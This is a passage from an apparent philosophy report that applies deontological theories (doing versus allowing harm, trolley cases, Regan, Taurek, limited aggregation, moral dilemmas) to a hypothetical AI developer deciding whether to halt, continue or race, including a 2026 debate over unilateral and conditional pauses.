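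Others deny that the puzzle is a paradox. If you have promised to meet a friend, you should go, even if staying away would somehow cause two strangers to keep their promises. Few people find this irrational. Your promise gives you a reason to keep it, but not a duty to maximize promise-keeping around the world. A constraint against killing could work in the same way. Foot went further and questioned whether morality includes any general aim of producing the best state of affairs. She thought this aim belongs to benevolence, which has to operate within the limits of justice. If she was right, Scheffler's question loses much of its force, because it rests on the assumption that a rational agent must aim for fewer violations.

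The replies of Nozick and of Kamm and Nagel both concern sacrificing one person for others. But in the running case, the same 8 billion people face both the developer's risk and the rivals' risk. Suppose a kidnapper is about to fire a revolver at Victor, who is unconscious. Two of its six chambers are loaded. The kidnapper will leave without firing if you first pull the trigger of another revolver, also pointed at Victor, with one of its six chambers loaded. Pulling the trigger halves Victor's chance of dying, and nobody else gains at his expense. Many people would think it permissible, and Victor would probably thank you if he woke up. Yet the risk you prevent is only twice the risk you impose, a ratio far below what most deontologists require before someone may kill one person to save others.

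Deontologists who oppose racing because it sacrifices some people for others are therefore relying on a weak argument. The reply based on promises is stronger, since it depends on what the agent does and would still apply if the victims were also the beneficiaries. But even someone who accepts that reply may feel that the constraint is weaker when breaking it is in the victim's interest.

You and the developer differ in other ways. You can't ask Victor, who is unconscious, but the developer can ask the public. If Victor woke up and told you not to shoot, you would have to put the gun down, even if he had misjudged the odds. You also know that the kidnapper will leave. Rival developers have not offered to become safer if this one races, so it is relying on its own forecast. If that forecast is wrong, it will have endangered everyone for nothing. Shooting also halves Victor's risk, while racing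 reduces each person's total risk of catastrophe by only a tenth.

### What halting leaves to rivals

If the developer stops and a rival later causes a catastrophe, the developer has not caused it. The developer is like Sassan after he has lowered his rifle. Its rivals are more dangerous than they would be if it raced, but only because of their own decisions.

On McMahan's test, a careful leader that stops only allows the harm careless companies then do, rather than enabling it, even if its lead was a barrier against them. This is because the developer provides that protection itself and has to keep working to maintain it. But if it sold its unfinished model to a careless rival on the way out, it would be contributing to whatever the rival did with the model.

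The distinction between doing and allowing harm may remove much of the conflict between the three options. Racing endangers everyone through the developer's own systems, and continuing wrongs 1,000 people, at least when the wrong comes from the developer's own outputs. Halting leaves the public exposed to rivals, but this counts as allowing harm. So do most of the deaths among dependent users, except those of people who have a claim to the service or whom the withdrawal itself injures. If the developer can protect these few people before it closes, halting breaks no constraint against doing harm.

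That option is expected to lead to about 8 million more deaths than racing. But deontologists have always recognized that an agent may be forbidden to do something that would save many lives, which is different from having no permissible option. A deontologist who thinks that enough deaths can override a constraint will still have to decide whether 8 million, a figure from a disputed forecast, are enough.

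### "Stop unilaterally, raise awareness"

In the autumn of 2026, several writers who agree that AI could kill everyone argued publicly over whether a careful company should stop on its own. On October 31, Scott Alexander's blog post *Against SURA* (2026) criticized a view he named "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). SURA holds that a company is morally obliged to stop if it takes alignment seriously (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), even if it expects the race to continue without it. The company's employees should, on this view, quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors. SURA also holds that countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries keep racing.

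Alexander's first choice is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. He objects that SURA comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", so he wants to preserve a fallback he calls Plan C. Under this plan, the leading companies that care about alignment would pause together for as long as their joint lead over everyone else lasted, which might be two months or six. They would use the time to study alignment with AI systems just short of superintelligence, then release their own superintelligence just before less careful companies overtook them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't arrange a global pause in time. He thinks some proposals would give up this fallback for a tiny improvement in the chances of a global pause, or none.

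The two sides are partly answering different questions. SURA, as Alexander defines it, is a constraint, because it tells each company to stop regardless of what others will do. A strategy that lacks a plan for the aftermath has a serious defect, but a constraint doesn't need such a plan. A guard may refuse to shoot a prisoner without first working out how to deal with Hans. He should still try to stop Hans by any permissible means, and a company that has halted can likewise campaign for a treaty or give away its safety research.

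The part about employees is harder to defend as a constraint. A chemist who designs antidotes in a weapons laboratory is in a different position from one who designs the weapons, and an alignment researcher may be more like the first. But that depends on what the research is for. If the company uses it to decide that the next model is safe enough to build, the researcher is helping with the race.

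Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied on November 2 that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing is to stop and tell others to stop, and you need "a damn good reason" to do anything else. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist but still calls building such a thing deontologically evil. If a good reason is enough, the rule has exceptions, and a developer could argue that its rivals give it such a reason. "Might" also needs a minimum probability, and any such threshold is difficult to set. Few people would apply the rule to a one-in-a-trillion chance, but it seems clearly to apply to a risk of 1 in 1,000.

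Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may well fail and that the world as a whole should prepare for that, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he denies that every person or group has to work on both plans. He also expects reasonable versions of SURA to do more good than harm, even to the prospects of Plan C, though he is unsure. Dividing the work among different groups suits a deontologist, who can refuse to build dangerous systems without claiming that nobody should prepare for a world in which others build them.

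Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares it with an openly domineering call for America to win the race and finds that, despite the difference in tone, the two "amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, the people who consider themselves the good guys build powerful AI as fast as they can so that the bad guys don't get there first. On Buterin's reading, the careful companies have to race now to gain a lead they can use later. In this report's terms, Plan C is a period of racing followed by a pause, and the constraint against endangering everyone applies to the racing whatever the company intends to do afterwards.

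Buterin's deeper argument is a version of the golden rule, which he found in Alexander's own earlier essays. Alexander had distinguished *asymmetric weapons*, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, from *symmetric* ones, such as violence, which work equally well for everyone. Racing is a symmetric weapon. Any company can tell itself that it is the careful one, and Buterin suspects that in most conflicts both sides have good grounds for thinking themselves right. The prevention claim can't be true of every company that makes it, because they can't all be more careful than one another. A particular company may still be right about itself, but its confidence is poor evidence of that, since its rivals are just as confident.

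Alexander answered with four analogies, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He would not ask Ukraine to surrender just because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, although he hates it, because bad people would dominate it if good people left. He grants that none of the analogies is perfect.

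The analogies to Ukraine's defence and to a country that keeps its weapons are least persuasive on the points that make racing most objectionable. Ukraine is fighting the army that invaded it, whereas a developer that races endangers billions of people who have attacked nobody. A country that keeps the weapons it has is closer to a developer that continues than to one that races. A better analogy for racing would be a country that builds a new kind of bomb, knowing that it might explode during assembly and destroy the world.

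Pace's replacements put this danger back in. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest them too. In another, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

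The Mexican example assumes a government strong enough to stop everybody. Such a government would make Plan C unnecessary, and Alexander proposes it only for a world without one. The doomsday company is the better test because it doesn't depend on that assumption. Most people would want the employee to quit. They might hesitate if the competitor was certain to finish its device and the employee's company had a good chance of building a harmless one first, but then "doomsday" would no longer describe what the company was making. Pace and Alexander disagree largely about how likely the careful company's own system is to kill everyone, which the running case fixes at 1 in 1,000.

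### A pause with a condition

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects the assumption, common in this debate, that stopping must be permanent. His *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes that a leading company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research too. The company would define the pause to fit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else, and would offer to adapt it as others joined. Its staff would move to alignment and to improving products, so they would not be out of work and free to join a rival. The company would resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause.

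The condition on Irving's pause gives rivals a reason to pause too. A rival that keeps going can hope to have the frontier to itself if the leader stops for good, but if the leader will come back, the rival gains only a temporary advantage, followed by the same dangerous race. The condition also answers Decker's objection that a pause can never end because nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has been solved. Irving's pause can end without that certainty, once the company sees how its rivals respond.

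Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) defends a similar plan for a whole country. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then proceed "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

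A pause matters only if it covers enough of a developer's work. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. Lifland thinks the forecasting model behind this figure slightly underestimates the delay. But if the figure is roughly right, a rival has little reason to treat such a delay as a concession, and if it didn't respond, that would be little evidence of how it would respond to a real pause.

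To see what a conditional pause could achieve in the running case, suppose that rivals follow with probability *q*. Suppose also that the total risk of catastrophe then falls to 4 in 1,000. If they don't follow, the developer resumes racing with a smaller lead, and the total is 9.5 in 1,000, slightly worse than if it had raced from the start. The total risk, in thousandths, is

4*q* + 9.5(1 − *q*) = 9.5 − 5.5*q*,

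which is lower than the 9 in 1,000 under racing whenever *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a 20 percent chance that rivals follow, the total would be 8.4 in 1,000, or 67.2 million expected deaths, which is 4.8 million fewer than racing immediately. Even if the pause cost the developer its whole safety advantage, so that failure brought the total back to 10 in 1,000, a chance of one in six would be enough to break even. These figures are as invented as the rest of the case, and a smaller benefit from success would raise the bar. But they show that even a consequentialist who favors racing should usually want to try a pause first if there is a fair chance that others will join.

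In practice, it is hard to tell whether the condition has been met. A rival might announce a pause and keep training in secret, or slow down for reasons of its own. Irving himself denies that it is always easier to get a company to agree to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one. A conditional commitment requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' strategies, which companies tend not to do. The developer will also be tempted to decide early that the others are not following.

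During a conditional pause, the existing systems stay on. In Alexander's dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause explains this to an opponent, who keeps objecting that China would race ahead even though the supporter is describing a pause in both countries. A developer that pauses in this way has chosen to continue for the time being. The users who depend on it are safe, but it still wrongs the 1,000 people whose rights its systems violate, unless it uses the time to fix the faults responsible, which some of the staff it moves to product work could do.

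A conditional pause is therefore a real alternative to racing immediately, and a developer that hasn't tried one can't honestly say that its rivals left it no choice. If the rivals also pause, the safety argument for racing disappears. If they don't, the developer has better evidence for its prediction that they would continue anyway, but it faces the same decision with a somewhat smaller lead.

A developer that pauses but says it will resume if others refuse to stop also needs to defend that intention. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it could be right for a country to form a sincere intention to retaliate with nuclear weapons, even though retaliating would be wrong, if the intention is likely to prevent a war. Many deontologists reply that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. On their view, a developer that has no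 right to race must not plan to race if others refuse to stop. It could still pause and invite others to join, but if they declined, it would have to stay paused.

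## How do deontologists rank options that all do harm?

Suppose that halting counts as killing the ten users who die without the developer's service. If the developer continues, it does 1,000 serious wrongs, and if it races, it also risks killing everyone. A constraint against doing harm then forbids all three options. Deontologists have proposed several rules for choosing among harms, which give different answers in this case.

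Some simplifications make the rules easier to compare. The ten expected deaths among users count as ten certain deaths. Harm done by rivals still counts as harm that the developer allows. Nothing about the 1,000 people justifies what happens to them, but it remains open whether saving ten lives could justify running the service that wrongs them.

### The driver and the bystander

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer it from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought the driver should plainly steer towards the one. Yet most people would be appalled if a judge had an innocent man executed to stop a mob from killing five hostages, even though one person would again die instead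 of five.

Foot explained the difference by the duties on each side. The driver has a negative duty, a duty not to injure, towards all six workmen. He can't fulfill it towards everyone, so he should "do the least injury he can". The judge has a negative duty to the innocent man but only a positive duty, a duty to help, to the hostages. Negative duties are generally stricter, so the judge must not kill the innocent man. Foot also argued that a hospital must not make a gas that would save five patients if making it would release fumes that kill another patient, who can't be moved.

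Each of these cases could describe a choice between halting and continuing. If halting kills the ten users, the developer is in the driver's position, with ten people who would die on one track and 1,000 who would suffer a lesser harm on the other. If halting only lets the users die, continuing is more like making the gas, because the service keeps ten people alive but injures 1,000 others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought that a driver who leaves his trolley on course toward five people kills them rather than letting them die, even if he is "just sitting there, doing nothing". Thomson later compared him to a motorist whose brakes fail and who takes his hands off the wheel. The motorist can't plausibly claim that he only let the people in front of him die. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, raises the possibility that the driver, at the time of his decision, is only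 letting an uncontrolled trolley run on, but that he would still kill the five because he started it.

In Thomson's best-known variation, the driver has fainted and a passerby is standing next to a switch. If the passerby does nothing, he lets five people die, and if he throws the switch, he kills one. Thomson thought in 1985 that the passerby may throw the switch. If she was right, that counts against Foot's explanation, because the stricter duty not to kill should forbid throwing it.

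In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson withdrew her earlier view that a bystander may turn the trolley onto one person to save five. She gave the bystander a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. Morality doesn't require him to do that, and few people would. But Thomson argued that someone who wouldn't give up his own life to do a good deed can't decently give up a stranger's. She thought this was true even if the bystander had no way to sacrifice himself. The workman on the side track isn't obliged to give up his life either, and hasn't agreed to. The driver may still turn the trolley, because otherwise he would kill five people who haven't agreed to die.

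Kamm is not persuaded, because it is often permissible to impose losses on others that one would refuse to bear oneself. A shopkeeper may put a competitor out of business to raise money for a good cause, even if she wouldn't close her own shop for it. Someone with a spare life preserver may throw it to five drowning people instead of one, even if he would have kept it to save his own life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William FitzPatrick similarly argues that people can't be morally required to sacrifice themselves but still have strong reasons to limit the damage.

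One can accept that the bystander may turn the trolley and still hold that killing is worse than letting die. Suppose there are five people on each track. If killing were no worse than letting die, the bystander could choose either track, but it seems clear that he must leave the switch alone. Kamm concludes that where turning the trolley is permissible, it is permissible despite this difference between killing and letting die.

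A developer is like the driver when its own hosted systems do the damage, since it runs them, and is a bystander when its rivals' systems do. A developer that has published its model's weights resembles what Kamm calls the bystanding driver, who has been thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch. He started the danger but no longer controls the trolley from the driver's seat, and Kamm thinks he may use the switch to turn it.

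### How much injury is least?

Foot's rule is easy to apply when every victim dies. But the developer has to compare ten deaths with 1,000 lesser harms, and Foot didn't say how to weigh one against the other. If the lesser harms are on average less than a hundredth as bad as a death, together they are less bad than ten deaths, and continuing does the least injury. If they are on average more than a hundredth as bad, halting does the least injury.

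To get a definite answer, suppose that 60 of the 1,000 people lose their jobs or homes because of false accusations, and that each of them suffers a tenth of the harm of dying. Suppose that each of the other 940 suffers a hundredth of it. The total is

60 × 0.1 + 940 × 0.01 = 15.4,

so continuing does as much injury as 15.4 deaths and halting does less. Racing does far more than either, because it adds 8 million expected deaths to the 15.4.

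The rule also needs limits. Thomson imagined a surgeon whose carelessness with a drug left five patients needing new organs. If they die, he will have killed them. He could save them by cutting up a healthy young man, and would then have killed one person instead of five, but he obviously may not do this. Thomson suggested that a duty to choose the smaller killing applies only when someone is choosing between two things to do "here and now". The surgeon has already poisoned his patients, whereas the trolley driver has not yet hit anyone. Thomson found it puzzling that the present tense should matter so much.

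The developer has not yet committed next month's violations, so its choice is like the driver's. Towards people it has already harmed, its position is more like that of the surgeon, or of the poisoner with the teapot, who may not kill a stranger to save the people already poisoned.

Kamm points out that even a trolley driver may not use just any means of killing fewer people. Suppose he can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge onto the track, or by setting off a bomb whose fragments will kill someone standing nearby. Either would kill one person instead of five, yet both seem wrong. How the agent causes injuries therefore matters, as well as how many he causes.

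### The fewest victims or the worst off

The American philosopher Tom Regan proposed more exact rules in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He held that all beings with an experienced life of their own, including people and many animals, have equal inherent value. From this he derived a respect principle, which forbids using such beings merely as a means to the greatest overall good. Warren (1987) explains in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory* that this principle in turn supports a duty not to harm them. The duty can be overridden, and Regan offered two principles for cases where avoiding harm to some would mean harming others.

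When every victim would suffer a comparable harm, Regan's *miniride principle* (short for "minimize overriding") requires overriding the rights of the few rather than those of the many. Everyone's rights count equally, so five equal rights outweigh one. When the harms are not comparable, his *worse-off principle* applies. If the harm to the few would leave them worse off than any of the many would be under any other option, we should override the rights of the many, however many there are.

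Regan considered harms comparable when they take away equal amounts of welfare. Death takes away every future opportunity for satisfaction, and Regan called it "the ultimate, the irreversible loss" (quoted in Abbate, *Comparing Lives and Epistemic Limitations*). Each of the ten users would lose more by dying than any one of the 1,000 would lose from a false accusation or a fake picture, so the worse-off principle requires the developer to continue if halting kills the ten.

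This respects the person with the most to lose, but it makes the number of people harmed irrelevant whenever the harms are unequal. The developer would have to continue even if its systems wronged a million people and halting would kill only one. Many people who agree that a life matters more than a job would reject that conclusion.

Regan argued that people in a crowded lifeboat should throw a dog overboard to save themselves, because the dog would lose fewer sources of satisfaction by dying than they would. He gave special weight to the satisfaction of making moral choices impartially. He also thought that a woman in the prime of life loses more by dying than her senile mother does. Abbate objects that such comparisons favor the privileged, since oppressed people often have fewer opportunities for the satisfactions Regan ranks highest. This objection could matter to a developer whose dependent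 users are mostly old, ill or poor. A developer that followed Regan might rank its users' lives in the same way, and some of those users came to depend on its service because they had few other opportunities.

### Should the numbers count at all?

Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, went further than Regan and denied that numbers matter, even when the harms are equal. Suppose a drug could save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to give all six the same chance of surviving, and would do the same if there were fifty strangers. He argued that "suffering is not additive in this way", because many people's mild headaches don't amount to a migraine for anyone. On his view, each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and no one would suffer the loss of all five.

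Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, had taken a similar view in a short reply printed after Foot's article. If a doctor gives the whole supply to the one patient, none of the other five can say the doctor owed it to them. They could complain if the doctor wasted the drug, but the doctor used it on someone who needed it. Anscombe thought that the larger number was a good reason to help the five, but that a doctor who didn't act on it wronged nobody.

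On Taurek's view, the developer can't defend continuing by citing the ten lives at stake, or defend halting by citing the 1,000 people who will be wronged. It has to compare one user with one victim. Although the user would die, Taurek's argument implies that the developer need not favor the user, as Parfit (1978) showed in *Innumerate Ethics*. Taurek reasoned that someone may save their own arm instead of a stranger's life, and that what the rest of us ought to do can't differ from what that person ought to do. It follows that a rescuer with no stake has no duty to save one person's life instead of another's arm. Most people would say that the arm's owner has a special permission that the rescuer lacks. If Taurek was right, however, the developer may either halt or continue.

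Equal concern for each person may also favor the larger group. If six people have equal claims to a drug, giving it to one of them leaves five claims unmet, while giving it to the other five leaves only one. Lawlor argues in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* that people can care about both numbers and equal chances. A developer that took this approach might flip a coin between groups of ten and eleven, but not between groups of ten and ten thousand.

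### Limited aggregation

Voorhoeve (2014) notes in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* that many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let anyone die to spare a great many others a very minor harm. Theories of *limited aggregation* try to explain both judgments by adding up only claims strong enough to compete with the strongest claim on the other side.

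In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) sets out Voorhoeve's version of limited aggregation. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The agent should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims. Kamm defends a similar view. If only one of two people can be saved from death, and saving one of them would also cure a third person's sore throat, the sore throat should not decide who is saved.

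Voorhoeve bases this limit on what people may do for themselves. It would be wrong to save your own finger instead of a stranger's life, so a claim to keep a finger can't compete with a claim to stay alive. A claim to avoid paralysis can, because you may save yourself from paralysis instead of saving the stranger.

In the running case, suppose that the 60 people who lose jobs or homes have relevant claims and the other 940 do not. The relevant harms of continuing are equivalent to 60 × 0.1 = 6 deaths, fewer than the ten that halting causes, so the developer should continue. Foot's rule gave the opposite result because it also counted the 940 smaller harms.

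In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) examines the biggest objection to this approach, which Joe Horton devised. Suppose that four lost limbs are as bad as one death and two lost fingers are as bad as one lost limb, but no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. A hospital can treat Ward A, where one person is dying, or Ward B, where 1,000 people will each lose a finger. It should treat Ward A. Then 100 people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five more arrive in Ward B. Under some versions of limited aggregation, the hospital should now switch to Ward B, because its five lost limbs outweigh the death and its 1,000 lost fingers outweigh the 100 lost limbs in Ward A. That is absurd, since Ward A gained far more patients than Ward B did.

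Hart thinks that theories with this result cannot be defended, but that other theories avoid it. No theory can avoid a different oddity, in which one group wins each of two separate comparisons, yet the losing groups win when the hospital combines the two choices into one. Hart argues that this is tolerable because combinations often behave differently from their parts. For example, a football team made up of the best individual players can lose to a team whose players work well together.

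This oddity could affect a developer with several products. The rule might favor continuing each product when the developer considers them separately, but halting all of them when it considers them together. The developer could then get the answer it wanted by choosing how to divide the decision.

Limited aggregation was also designed for choices about whom to save, so applying it to choices about whom to harm takes an extra step. As Tomlin notes, someone can hold that we should save many people from small harms without holding that we may kill one person to do it. If halting and continuing both do harm, the choice between them at least has the same kind of duty on each side, as the rescue cases do.

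### Judgment, fixed orderings and specified rights

The philosopher W. D. Ross doubted that any formula could settle conflicts between moral duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he described several basic duties, including to keep promises, to make up for past wrongs, to help others and not to harm them. Each is a real reason to act, but a weightier duty can override it. Ross thought that the duty not to harm was generally stronger than the duty to help, but that the decision in a particular case had to rest on judgment.

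A developer that followed Ross would consider things the other rules leave out, such as promises it had made to its users and the harm it had already done to people like the 1,000. But two sincere people could weigh the same considerations and disagree, and Ross's theory doesn't provide a way to tell which of them is wrong. A company that judges its own case can also easily persuade itself that its weightiest duty is the profitable one. Ross would have accepted that judgment is fallible, but denied that a neater theory would be more accurate.

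A fixed ordering leaves much less room for self-serving judgment. An agent ranks the rules in advance and obeys a lower one only when it doesn't conflict with a higher one. The developer might rank not killing first, not wronging people in lesser ways second, and saving lives third. If halting kills ten people, it breaks the highest rule, so the developer should continue.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes two problems with ranking moral rules in a fixed order. The first, which Ross raised, is that hardly any rule always outweighs another. Preventing harm matters more than keeping a promise to return a weapon to a friend who has lost his mind, but a very important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm. The second is that a rule can conflict with itself. Foot's trolley driver breaks the rule against killing whichever track he takes, so ranking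 that rule against others doesn't help him choose.

Some philosophers deny that rights ever conflict. On their view, a right seems to give way in an emergency only because people have described it too broadly. Your right to your car, stated in full, is a right that nobody take it except in circumstances such as a medical emergency, so someone who takes it to save a child's life doesn't infringe your right. The workman on the side track might likewise have a right that nobody kill him, except by turning away a threat that would otherwise kill more people. This would partly answer Kamm's challenge to deontologists to explain exactly what form a constraint on harming people takes if it allows the driver to turn the trolley.

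Thomson made a strong objection to such *specified rights* in earlier work. To write the exceptions into a right, you must already know which acts are permissible, so the right can't explain why they are permissible. Whoever takes the car also seems to owe its owner something afterwards, which is hard to explain if taking it infringed no right. For the developer, specified rights guarantee that the users' and victims' rights don't conflict, but some other rule has to determine what those rights are.

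### The rules applied to the running case

The table shows which option comes first under each rule, using the same invented figures for the 1,000 violations. The middle column covers the case where halting kills all ten users, and the last column covers the case where it only lets them die, which is closer to the truth for most users of a hosted model.

| Rule | Halting kills the ten | Halting lets the ten die |
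|---|---|---|
| Do the least injury | Halt (10 deaths against the equivalent of 15.4) | Halt |
| Override the fewest rights if harms are comparable; otherwise spare the worst off | Continue | Halt |
| Ignore the numbers | Halt or continue | Halt, unless saving one life justifies each wrong |
| Add up only relevant claims | Continue (10 deaths against the equivalent of 6) | Halt, if harm done counts more than about 1.7 times as much as harm allowed |
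| Weigh duties by judgment | No fixed answer | No fixed answer, but a stronger case for halting |
| Fixed order: don't kill, don't otherwise wrong people, save lives | Continue | Halt |
| Specify rights so that they never conflict | No answer until someone specifies the rights | Halt |

Two verdicts, those of Regan's worse-off principle and the fixed ordering, switch from continuing to halting. Both favored continuing only because halting killed people. If the users have no right to the service, a developer that halts overrides nobody's rights, so the worse-off principle no longer protects the users. Regan's wording leaves some doubt about this, since his principles cover cases where an innocent individual will be harmed "even if we decide to do nothing". Someone who thinks letting a person die can also override their rights would still choose to continue.

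Under limited aggregation, the change depends on how much worse it is to do harm than to allow it. Doing harm equivalent to six deaths is worse than allowing ten deaths if harm done counts more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as much as harm allowed. Most deontologists think harm done counts for much more than that.

Doing the least injury means halting, whether halting kills the ten or only lets them die. If halting kills them, this result depends on the figures for the 1,000. Were each of the 940 to suffer a three-hundredth of the harm of dying instead of a hundredth, the total would fall from 15.4 to about 9.1, and the developer should continue. If halting only lets the ten die, the developer should still halt, because continuing would injure some people to help others, as the hospital would by making the gas.

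Real users would not all fit into one column. Suppose that two of the ten have paid for a service that the developer promised to keep running, so that shutting it down kills those two and lets the other eight die. Regan's worse-off principle and the fixed ordering go back to continuing, because even two killings are enough. Under limited aggregation, if harm done counts *k* times as much as harm allowed, halting comes first when

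6*k* > 2*k* + 8,

which means that *k* must be greater than 2. If the developer first moved those two users to another service, it would be back in the last column. A small number of people with a special claim can therefore change the answer, and protecting them may be much easier than deciding which rule is right.

Racing doesn't come first anywhere in the table. It wrongs the same 1,000 people as continuing and adds a risk of its own, so continuing is better whenever the comparison covers only harm the developer does. Racing's advantage is that it prevents harm by rivals. A follower of Ross could give that enough weight to choose racing, but would have to accept endangering people to prevent only twice as many expected deaths.

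Racing can look better than it should if a developer weights claims by probability and compares racing only with halting. Tomlin mentions Michael Otsuka's view that many people's small risks of death should not add up to outweigh one person's certain and serious harm. On that view, the developer might treat each person's 1 in 1,000 risk from racing as too small to compete with the ten certain deaths from halting, and so ignore 8 million expected deaths. But continuing would also save those ten users, so saving them is no reason to race.

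### What is left to compare

When halting and continuing both do harm, the distinction between doing and allowing harm no longer helps the developer choose. The severity of the harms still does. It favors continuing if the developer compares the victims one by one, since nothing that happens to the 1,000 is as bad as dying. It favors halting if enough lesser harms can together outweigh death.

Whether a harm can be reversed is a separate consideration. A developer can correct a false accusation and help someone find a new job, but it can't bring back a user who has died. Some violations are irreversible too, such as exposing a patient's medical history to thousands of people. The options also differ in how easily the developer can reverse them. A developer that continues this month can still halt next month, but by then there will be more victims. It can also restart a service it has halted,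 but too late for some of the people who needed it.

The origin of the threat, by contrast, favours halting. Thomson's bystander turns a trolley already heading for five people, and Thomson thought in 1985 that anyone may deflect an existing danger, such as a boulder or an avalanche, from five people onto one. Creating a new danger seems harder to justify, as in Kamm's example of the bomb. Most of the users who die when a service shuts down die of illnesses they already had, whereas the 1,000 were in no danger from the developer's systems until it ran them. Even someone who classes halting as killing could therefore think that it is a less serious kind of killing than most, and that continuing keeps creating new dangers.

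Racing also creates a new danger, but to people whom rivals already endanger. The man whom Kamm's bomb kills was safe until the driver set it off. A case of Foot's is closer. A party of cavers is trapped by rising water behind a large man stuck in the exit. They will all drown, including him, unless they blast him out with dynamite, which would kill him. Foot thought it reasonable to use the dynamite, because he will die either way and the others need not. If rivals were certain to kill everyone, a developer could make a similar argument for racing. In the running case, the public has a 99 percent chance of surviving if the developer doesn't race, so the people whom racing endangers have a great deal to lose.

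The distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm hardly helps rank the options, because a developer normally needs neither its users' deaths nor the violations to achieve its aims. A deontologist who thinks that rights can be overridden when enough lives are at stake could still permit racing if they set the threshold below the 8 million deaths that racing is expected to prevent overall.

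A more radical step would be to give up the distinction between doing and allowing, so that deaths caused by rivals counted as much as deaths caused by the developer. Racing would then be better than continuing, even for someone who, like Taurek, refuses to add up harms, because it wrongs the same 1,000 people and reduces everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe from 10 in 1,000 to 9 in 1,000. The case for continuing instead of racing depends on holding the developer more responsible for what its own systems do than for what its rivals' systems do.

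## Can every available option be wrong?

A developer can use a rule to identify the least bad of several harmful options without showing that choosing it is permissible. If halting, continuing and racing all violate people's rights, a developer that picks the least bad option still does wrong. Philosophers call this a *moral dilemma*, though in everyday use the term also covers agonizing decisions that have a right answer.

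Most famous moral philosophers thought dilemmas in this strict sense were impossible. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, quotes Kant's view that "a conflict of duties and obligations is inconceivable". Mill and Ross also assumed that an adequate theory would always leave people something permissible to do. Many philosophers have argued otherwise only in the last sixty years or so. If they are right, a developer can't clear itself of wrongdoing just by showing that its other options were no better.

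### Not knowing which duty prevails

Some of the ranking rules favor halting in the running case and others favor continuing, but that doesn't make it a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes *epistemic* conflicts, in which one duty prevails but the agent can't tell which, from *ontological* conflicts, in which neither prevails. Everybody accepts that epistemic conflicts happen, but only ontological conflicts are dilemmas.

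Jean-Paul Sartre described a French student whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French forces, but his mother lived with him and he was her only consolation. Some philosophers think he was unsure only about the facts, and that he should have gone if he had known he would help defeat the Germans and stayed if he had known he wouldn't. Others think the two duties were equally weighty, in which case more information would not have helped, and only then did he face a dilemma.

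The running case fixes the facts, so any remaining doubt about it is moral. But moral doubt can also come from not knowing the right answer. McConnell (1978) points out in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* that historians and physicists often have evidence for two conflicting hypotheses, and they don't conclude that the question has no correct answer.

McConnell also argues that belief in dilemmas fits badly with how people behave. They ask for advice when two duties conflict, and it would be useless to tell them that they ought to do both. Defenders of dilemmas can reply that people ask because they can't be sure their dilemma is genuine. McConnell answers that if nobody can ever be sure, nobody has grounds for thinking that any dilemma is genuine. But people can have good grounds for a belief without being sure of it. A patient may have good evidence that a disease is incurable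 and still be sensible to get a second opinion, because a mistake would be so serious.

A developer doesn't face a moral dilemma just because every option harms someone. Sayre-McCord excludes cases in which breaking a promise is the right thing to do, even if the agent owes an apology afterwards. For the developer to face a dilemma, each option would have to violate someone's rights, not merely infringe them with justification.

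### Two kinds of dilemma

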